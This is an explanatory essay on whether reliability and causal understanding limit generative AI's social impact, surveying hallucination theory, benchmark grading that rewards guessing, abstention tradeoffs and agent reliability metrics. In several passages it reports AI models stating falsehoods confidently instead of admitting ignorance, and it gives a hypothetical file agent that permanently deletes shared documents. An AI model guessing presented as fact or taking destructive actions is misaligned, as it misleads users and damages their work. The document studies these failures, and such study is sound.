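# Reliability and World-Understanding as Limits on the Social Impact of Generative AI

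## The argument and the terms it uses

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or computer code resembling the material its developers trained it on. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft soon released their own products. People quickly compared the technology to the internet, but many researchers think the comparison overrates it. The systems make mistakes, often odd ones, and they seem to have a poor understanding of why things happen, such as why a glass breaks when it hits the floor or why a woman who believes the shop is shut stays at home.

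Written out, the sceptical argument goes like this:

1. Current generative models err often.
2. They lack a robust grasp of physical and psychological causes.
3. Change on the scale of the internet requires reliability and such a grasp.
4. So generative AI needs large improvements before it can change society that much.

The argument is valid. If internet-scale change requires both reliability and understanding, lacking either is enough to hold it back. The conclusion therefore still follows if a defender gives up the claim about errors or the claim about causes, but not both. An opponent can also dispute the requirement itself. Perhaps a technology can transform offices and schools while making many mistakes and understanding nothing, in which case the sceptics could be right about the models and still wrong in their conclusion. The word "often" is also vague, since an error rate that is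 acceptable in a tool for drafting birthday speeches would be unacceptable in a pharmacy.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

Older machine-learning systems mostly classify or score things, such as flagging an email as spam or a loan as risky. A generative model learns the structure of its data well enough to produce new samples that resemble it (*The Ethics of Generative AI*, 2025). A language model is a generative model that produces text.

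Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a long-standing critic of inflated claims for AI, describes how language models are trained in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal settings so that the missing word gets a higher probability. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about 175 billion such settings. After enough rounds of this on web pages, books, and other text, the model writes fluently. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on conversations, instructions, and the choices of human workers who pick the best of several answers.

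A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools and reacting to the results. If asked about a software bug, a chatbot suggests a fix, while an agent opens the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. An agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone has checked its work. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), agents have more potential for society-wide harm than plain language models.

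A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to score a model. GSM8K has more than eight thousand school word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of problems that range from undergraduate exercises to research questions. Many claims about what models can do rest on scores like these, and Mitchell gives good reasons to read them with care. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that its training data included the earlier problems. A score also counts right answers regardless of how the model reached them.

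### Errors and understanding are separate matters

A system can be reliable without understanding what it does, and it can understand and still make mistakes. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly every time without understanding what a quantity is, while an experienced carpenter who knows why a long shelf sags still occasionally cuts a board too short.

Mitchell describes a 2018 neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, but relied partly on rulers to do so. Rulers often appeared in the malignant photographs it was trained on, so a ruler in the picture made the network more likely to classify the lesion as malignant. In a hospital that photographed lesions the same way, the network might have stayed accurate for years.

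Several critics nonetheless tie reliability and understanding together. The central claim of the psychologist Gary Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) is that a system that does not reason over a detailed internal model of the world will get some things right and then fail, especially when circumstances differ from its training data. Mitchell went further at a scientific meeting in February 2024, where she called "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation" the core of what understanding means, according to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*. Her evidence was a letter puzzle that she and Martha Lewis had given to people and to the GPT models of the time. If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? Both people and the models answered ijkm. When the puzzle used an alphabet in a scrambled order, people still did well,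 but the models did worse.

If "understanding" is defined to include reliability, every failure in a new situation is by definition a failure of understanding, and the argument needs one premise fewer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead counts some failures of understanding as unreliability. It defines reliability as a system's ability to consistently perform its intended function, and its examples of unreliability include failures to infer basic causal relationships. *AI and World Models* makes the strongest demand. It holds that an AI system can be reliable and certifiable only if engineers have a workable theory of the whole system, including an explicit model of the physical, social and mental worlds that is built with symbolic AI or conventional software rather than neural networks.

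It seems better to treat the link between reliability and understanding as an empirical claim that could be false. A calculator is reliable without understanding because arithmetic holds no surprises. Marcus is talking about open-ended situations, where surprises are normal, and he may well be right that only understanding will produce reliability there. But a definition can't establish that, so we have to check how often models fail in unfamiliar cases and whether a missing grasp of causes explains the failures.

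### As big as the internet, or as big as the industrial revolution

Internet-scale change means change in work, communication and institutions about as wide and deep as the internet brought. That is a large change, but much smaller than what some people mean when they call AI "transformative". The stronger sense dates from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or more significant than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept taking this to mean something smaller, so his colleague Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct them in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* by charting six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial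 revolution is much larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death and both world wars.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, clear up the confusion by distinguishing three levels of technological change. A narrowly transformative technology changes one domain in a way that nobody can reverse in practice, as nuclear weapons changed war. A transformative technology does so across most important aspects of life, as electricity did. A radically transformative technology brings change equal to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The internet, which they list with the computer among the general-purpose technologies since 1980, belongs at the same level as electricity.

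The choice of yardstick matters because the two levels of social change require different things from AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect radical change to come from systems that can perform the majority of economically relevant tasks. For the level below, they think it plausible that better language models would be enough, by letting people deal with computers in ordinary language. A system that does most of the world's work has to be dependable, but one that people consult while still using their own judgement can be less so. A sceptic who shows that AI cannot yet replace most workers has therefore made a good case against a new industrial revolution but hardly weakened the comparison with the internet. The argument uses the internet as its yardstick, which makes the sceptic's case harder because AI has to do less to match it.

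Specialists take the possibility of change of this size seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank among historical technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the highest level, comparable to the rise of humans, for a total of 70% at the level of electricity or above. These forecasts are opinions, and they don't show which improvements the experts assumed would happen by then.

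### Where the argument came from

The worry about causes predates ChatGPT and at first had little to do with chatbots. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues asked which ingredients of human thought the neural networks of the day lacked. They named intuitive physics and intuitive psychology as the "start-up software" of a human mind. Two-month-old infants expect objects to persist, to hold together and not to pass through one another. At around three months, they begin to distinguish characters who hinder others from neutral ones.

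Lake and colleagues give an example of why the psychological part is hard to fake. If one figure heads for a box and another gets in its way, the second looks like it is hindering the first. But if the box contains something harmful that the first figure doesn't know about, the same movements look like protection. A system that had learned "blocking is bad" would need an exception for this case, another for the case where the first figure is a villain, and so on without end. A system that represents what each figure wants and believes can work out whether the blocking is bad.

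The main example was Frostbite, an old Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between ice floes. A game-playing network trained on about 924 hours of play scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after two hours of practice. Improved versions reached 83% and then 96%, but still needed far more practice than any person does. People could also switch goals immediately, such as aiming for the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, while the network would have needed retraining.

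The article's caveats limit how far it can be cited against today's models. Lake and colleagues expected that later networks might acquire intuitive physics and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and use this to predict their actions). They also wrote that their article had "little pertinence" to AI that is not modeled on human thought, and they made no prediction about society.

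Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, set out ten concerns about neural networks, among them that what they learn is shallow and transfers badly. A well-known video had credited an Atari system with realising that the best way to win Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall, is to dig a tunnel through the wall. But a newer system of the same kind failed when researchers at the company Vicarious shifted the paddle's height slightly or put a wall in mid-screen. Marcus argued that it had not learned the concept of a wall. He found the same pattern in reading tests, where adding distracting sentences to a passage cut the average accuracy of sixteen systems from 75% to 36%.

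Marcus found better examples in language models. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a prompt in which six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined. GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis later tested GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one prompt, a person with a cold adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." It also proposed sawing a door in half to get a wide table through the doorway, and suggested that a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague ran the 157 tests for them. They published the tests as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020).

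*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* soon replied by putting Marcus's old GPT-2 questions to GPT-3 inside an imaginary conversation with Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as answering clearly and correctly. GPT-3 answered them all correctly. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in which a bigger model passes the test that supposedly required true intelligence, and the critics then find a slightly harder one. Marcus and Davis had a partial answer. They knew that a longer prompt got GPT-3 to call the juice safe, but they objected that nobody could tell in advance which wording would work. In this exchange, the optimists seem right that the model could answer such questions, but the critics also seem right that nobody could rely on it to do so.

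Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, attributed such failures to "shortcut learning", in which a network learns statistical associations that give correct answers in training for the wrong reasons. She added that what people find effortless is often hardest for machines, because people are mostly unaware of the common sense they use. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) gave the same diagnosis but fairly criticized calls for common sense in AI for not making clear what having it would mean. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described a field openly divided over whether the models understood the situations that language describes.

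Far fewer people have argued that large social change *requires* reliability and understanding. Marcus came closest when he wrote that we should not trust AI in homes, on roads or in hospitals unless it behaves reliably, and that getting there would take "a more fundamental rethink". But people use plenty of things they don't fully trust, and he and Davis conceded that commercial uses for GPT-3 might emerge. Mitchell, in The Yale Review, still holds that the models are inconsistent and lack humanlike understanding. She also writes sympathetically about scholars who group them with writing, the printing press and the internet as technologies that transform society over time. Evidently one can accept everything the critics say about the models and still expect the models to matter a great deal.

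### The strongest models in December 2026

The seventeen frogs example comes from a seven-year-old model. One measure of progress since then is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute records that on April 20, 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on the software tasks of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours. The median expert in the institute's survey had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

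As of December 2026, the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, but they still make mistakes.

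## False statements and why models make them

The best-known mistake language models make is hallucination, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The wording of such an answer doesn't show that it is a guess, so someone who doesn't already know the correct answer can't spot the error.

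Other wrong answers have different causes. A model may have the right facts but reason incorrectly from them, for example by copying a list of prices correctly and getting the total wrong. It may misread an instruction and accurately summarize the wrong chapter. Its knowledge may also be out of date, so that it names a minister who has since resigned. The remedies also differ, since a web search can correct the minister's name but not the total.

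These categories overlap, and researchers draw the lines in different places. Kalai and colleagues count it as a hallucination when DeepSeek-V3 answers that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, although everything needed for the right answer is in the question. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called TrapQA to separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. Its smaller part covers everyday choices of action. In the larger part, each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, adds a fact that rules one of them out, and asks for the name. In the names-only version of these questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models got between 2.5% and 37.2% of 2,925 questions wrong, without web access. The researchers also asked the models about the deciding facts separately, and many of the errors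 came from models that had answered those questions correctly. Some of what people call hallucination is therefore closer to a reasoning error, which more knowledge would not fix.

### How true text can produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, the word-prediction stage of training. Models sometimes repeat falsehoods from their training text, but the paper's main result is that a model will produce falsehoods even if that text contains no errors.

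The argument compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile in which half the statements come from the training text, and so are valid, and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let E be the number of plausible errors. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/E, the sorter accepts it as valid, and otherwise the sorter rejects it. The theorem then connects the two jobs:

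writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures poor calibration, the mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

The factor of 2 comes from the sorter's mistakes. When the sorter accepts a false statement, that statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the pile, because E errors share half of it, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much. If the sorter instead rejects some true statements, these have a certain share of the training text, and a well-calibrated model gives the same total share of its output to statements below the threshold. The true ones can take up at most V/E of that share, since none has a probability above 1/E, so the rest must go to false statements.

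The two subtracted terms are usually small. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about half a percent. Pretraining also keeps δ small, because if δ were large, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would bring it closer to its training text. So if a newly pretrained model would missort 10% of statements, it will write falsehoods nearly 20% of the time.

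It is hard to tell true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. Spelling follows rules, so models rarely misspell, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

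Facts that appear only once in the training data help predict a model's errors about facts missing from it. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen exactly once so far. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others, while one who has seen every species fifty times has probably missed few. Similarly, many birthdays that appear only once in the data suggest that many more are missing. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can reduce its error rate to roughly the share of facts that appear once, so the bound is close to exact in this simplified setting.

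The theory explains wrong birthdays better than it explains invented references to books and articles, a well-known kind of hallucination. Publications are listed repeatedly in CVs, catalogues and other people's bibliographies, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument published in Nature. They suggest another cause, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" also come from a poor representation. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and they receive this word as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts the Ds correctly by first spelling the word out.

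### Tests that reward guessing

The later training that turns a model into a chatbot removes many of its falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues blame much of what remains on how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Of the ten influential benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gave only a little.

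OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the paper, shows how this distorts a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, the company's o4-mini model answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it makes nearly three times as many false statements.

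Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers, as some school exams do, and stating the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is greater than zero exactly when p is greater than t.

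With t at 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) Abstaining always scores 0. At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
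|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. As Kalai and colleagues point out in the Nature version, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They also used SimpleQA to test whether four leading models from 2025 respond to a stated rule. When the question included a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) rose from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

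All-or-nothing grading provably rewards guessing, but it is less certain how much of models' guessing it causes. To measure this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such grading and compare them, which neither paper does.

### How often current models are wrong

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions with short, checkable answers, and a grading program marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. About 3% of the dataset is faulty, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, so a perfect score is unrealistic. The best of the four models in the Nature tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 71% right and about 28% wrong.

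Those models are now a year old. Better figures for late 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis covering business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's score as the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with abstentions and partly correct answers counting as zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the test came out in November 2025, only four of forty models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

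Models have improved quickly since then. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and gets 79% of the questions right, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%.

The same results give Claude Fable 5.2 a much more alarming "hallucination rate" of 57%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model failed to get right, which here is about 12 out of 21. A person who asks the model one of these hard questions has a 12% chance of getting a false answer. The 57% is the chance that, when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a false one instead of declining or answering in part. Headlines often present the hallucination rate as if it were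 the overall chance of a false answer.

The second kind of figure can also make a model look better than it is, because a low hallucination rate doesn't prove wide knowledge. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the current version, at 4%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

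AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA mainly test recall, whereas many people now use chatbots that search the web before answering. Searching reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues note that it doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores higher than admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing useful. Searching also introduces new errors, since a model can misreport a page or attribute a claim to the wrong one.

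In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, affected 20%. An entirely true answer could count towards the 45% if it cited the wrong page, so the figure is not a hallucination rate. It is also out of date, because the companies have since replaced the models behind these products.

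Error rates vary so much between tests mainly because the tests count different things. They also depend on the difficulty of the questions, so a test that drops its easy questions will show a higher error rate than a typical user encounters. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If a model gets 99% of its claims right and the errors are independent, an answer with twenty claims will contain at least one falsehood 18% of the time. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains a single material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

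### Questions about things that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids most of the work of checking whether answers are true by asking about things that don't exist, so that any description is a fabrication. Its 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Dock Hill miners' strike", were made by recombining pieces of real ones, and any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents were discarded. Some questions leave existence open ("Is there anything called X?"), while others assume it ("What does X mean?"). A language model judged whether each reply declined to answer, and all those that didn't counted as hallucinations.

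On average, the six core models said a nonexistent thing existed 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did, and described it as if it were real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, placed a fictitious "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the disaster a second name.

The six core models don't represent the state of the art well, because they are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and date from 2023 to 2025. Their overall failure rates range from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. But newer models show the same gap. On a subset of made-up terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model, failed on 6.3% of the questions about whether the terms exist and 41.6% of those about what they mean. Google has since released Gemini 4, which wasn't among the 23 models in the study.

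Some of these failures seem excusable. A doctor could explain the made-up term "levamisole dermatitis" without inventing anything, because levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflamed skin. The scoring partly allows for this by counting a reply as declining to answer if it openly guesses a term's meaning from its parts. But the scoring also misses some falsehoods. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that had declined to answer and found invented or incorrect information elsewhere in 17% of them.

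Few people ask chatbots about imaginary diseases, but many ask about obscure real ones, and the results are relevant to those questions too. Across models and question types, the rate at which models declined questions about nonexistent things correlated strongly with the rate for rare real things (0.78) and only weakly with the rate for common things (0.31). Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots with web search often decline questions about nonexistent things, probably because the search finds nothing. Search helps less with an obscure real disease, because it may find a few pages and the model may still get the details wrong.

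### What it costs to say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, though many writers have described it that way since Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) began this line of theory. The bound applies to calibrated models, such as those fresh from pretraining. A system that answers only from a calculator and a database of answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates and is easy to build. By the same theorem, a language model that makes no errors must have a large δ, which means its output no longer follows the statistics of its training text. Users lose little by this, because they want true answers rather than typical text.

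This reply refutes the claim that false statements are inevitable, but a system that declines most questions isn't much use. Kalai and colleagues measured this tradeoff on SimpleQA by having the model answer each question twice and then judge whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the model gives the first answer; otherwise it declines. The table shows the results per hundred questions, with the numbers of wrong and declined answers calculated from the published scores.

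| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Declined, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

GPT-5 lost 7 right answers while avoiding 30 wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 while avoiding 19. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily someone can catch it. Most users would probably accept GPT-5's trade for a question about medication but not for a trivia question.

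A model could in principle abstain without losing any right answers, by declining only the questions it would get wrong. The results for two small models in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, come close to showing this. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities acceptably, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Caution made other models less useful, with GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declining about half the questions.

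Developers struggle to train a model to decline only the questions it can't answer. As Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration*, training a model to say "I don't know" can make it withhold things it has learned, while training it only on correct answers pushes it to guess.

There is some evidence that models contain useful information about their own ignorance that isn't fully used in their answers. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how ten small models chose between answering and declining. The models' internal activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, yet they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that favor answering act early, while parts that favor declining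 act later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small add-on program that read the activity of these parts raised the share of correct choices by 12.2 percentage points and cut needless refusals by a factor of 2.5. The study covered only single questions, and whether an agent can tell that it has failed at a whole task is a harder question.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had more mixed results with Qwen3-14B, another small model, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a separate component to release only the model's answers that seemed likely enough to be right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the model's own confidence released answers to 20.2%, and 23% of those were wrong. The new component was better on both measures, but it still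 left more than two thirds of the questions unanswered. On a second set of questions, which it hadn't trained on, it scored worse than a system that declines every question.

The strongest models decline far fewer questions, mainly because they know more. Claude Fable 5.2 declines at most about 9% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, but it answers incorrectly more often than it declines.

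## Reliability as distinct from average accuracy

A score such as Claude Fable 5.2's 79% on AA-Omniscience is an average over many questions. It doesn't show whether the model would get the same questions right if asked again, or how much damage its wrong answers could do. If two systems have the same score, one can therefore be much more useful than the other.

Sometimes two models with the same average accuracy differ only in cost and speed. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 58 of 63 runs, but Fable 5.1 cost $75 for the whole set, while Opus 5 cost $120 and took nearly twice as long per run.

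Two agents with the same accuracy can also differ in how much harm their failures do, so an office should not treat them as interchangeable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine two agents that manage files, each completing 80% of its tasks. When the first fails, it puts a document in the wrong folder, and somebody moves it back in a few seconds. The second has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

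### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With a single try, both equal ordinary accuracy. As k increases, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

Suppose two agents both have an average accuracy of 80%. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8) is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (pass@8) is 1 − 0.2⁸, or almost 100%. A steady agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 80%.

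| Tries (k) | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Steady agent, pass@k and pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41% | 80% |
| 8 | >99.9% | 17% | 80% |

Someone who uses the erratic agent has to check everything, because it can fail any task, including one it did correctly yesterday. But if checking is easy, the erratic agent is the better of the two. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can rerun it until the tests pass and will eventually get nearly every task done. Retrying doesn't help with the steady agent, because it fails the same tasks every time. But once its users know which tasks those are, they can give it the other four fifths and stop checking, as long as the work stays the same.

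These two agents have the lowest and highest pass^8 possible with 80% average accuracy. Pass^8 is 17% when every task carries the same risk of failure and 80% when the agent always fails the same tasks and always passes the rest.

Real agents' failures are partly concentrated on particular tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks based on requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest can reach and afford. The agents had to work from messy files that sometimes contradicted each other, and they made three attempts at each task in each set-up. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, passing 62.5% of attempts. It passed at least once in 75.1% of its sets of three attempts and all three times in 48.8%. If every task had carried the same risk of failure, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%. GPT-6 Astra's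 failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, which makes them easier to plan around. Even so, about a quarter of its sets included both a pass and a failure.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Pass^k measures only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how engineers in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling judge whether a system is dependable. They took four dimensions of reliability from these fields (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and defined twelve metrics for them.

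Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The erratic agent scores 0.36 and the steady agent scores 1. Other metrics measure whether an agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.

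Robustness means that an agent keeps working when conditions change. Prompt robustness, for example, is the agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when customers write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", the agent scores 0.75. The same kind of ratio measures robustness to faulty tools and to changes in data format.

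An agent is predictable if people can tell when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent, after each task, how confident it is that it succeeded. An agent that gets 70% of its tasks right and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user decide which results to check. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. It is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Rabanser and colleagues subtract this average from 1, so higher scores are better. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. If it instead reported 95% confidence on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.97.

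In this framework, safety covers only how often an agent breaks a rule, such as by charging a customer the wrong amount, and how severe the violations are. Minor violations have a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and the worst ones 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average weight of those violations.

This formula can produce odd rankings. An agent that commits a minor violation on one task in ten scores 0.975, while one that commits the worst kind on one task in fifty scores 0.98. Most companies would much prefer the agent with the lower score. Because averages hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

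### Two years of progress on the Princeton metrics

Rabanser and colleagues applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer service worker who talks to a simulated customer and changes database records, for instance to rebook a flight. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

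Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent on every task five times. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice, but results still varied because of small differences in how servers do the calculations. They also reworded every task five times and introduced faults into a fifth of the calls to outside tools.

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models, but gains in reliability were small. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of actions makes it easier for agents to behave consistently, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

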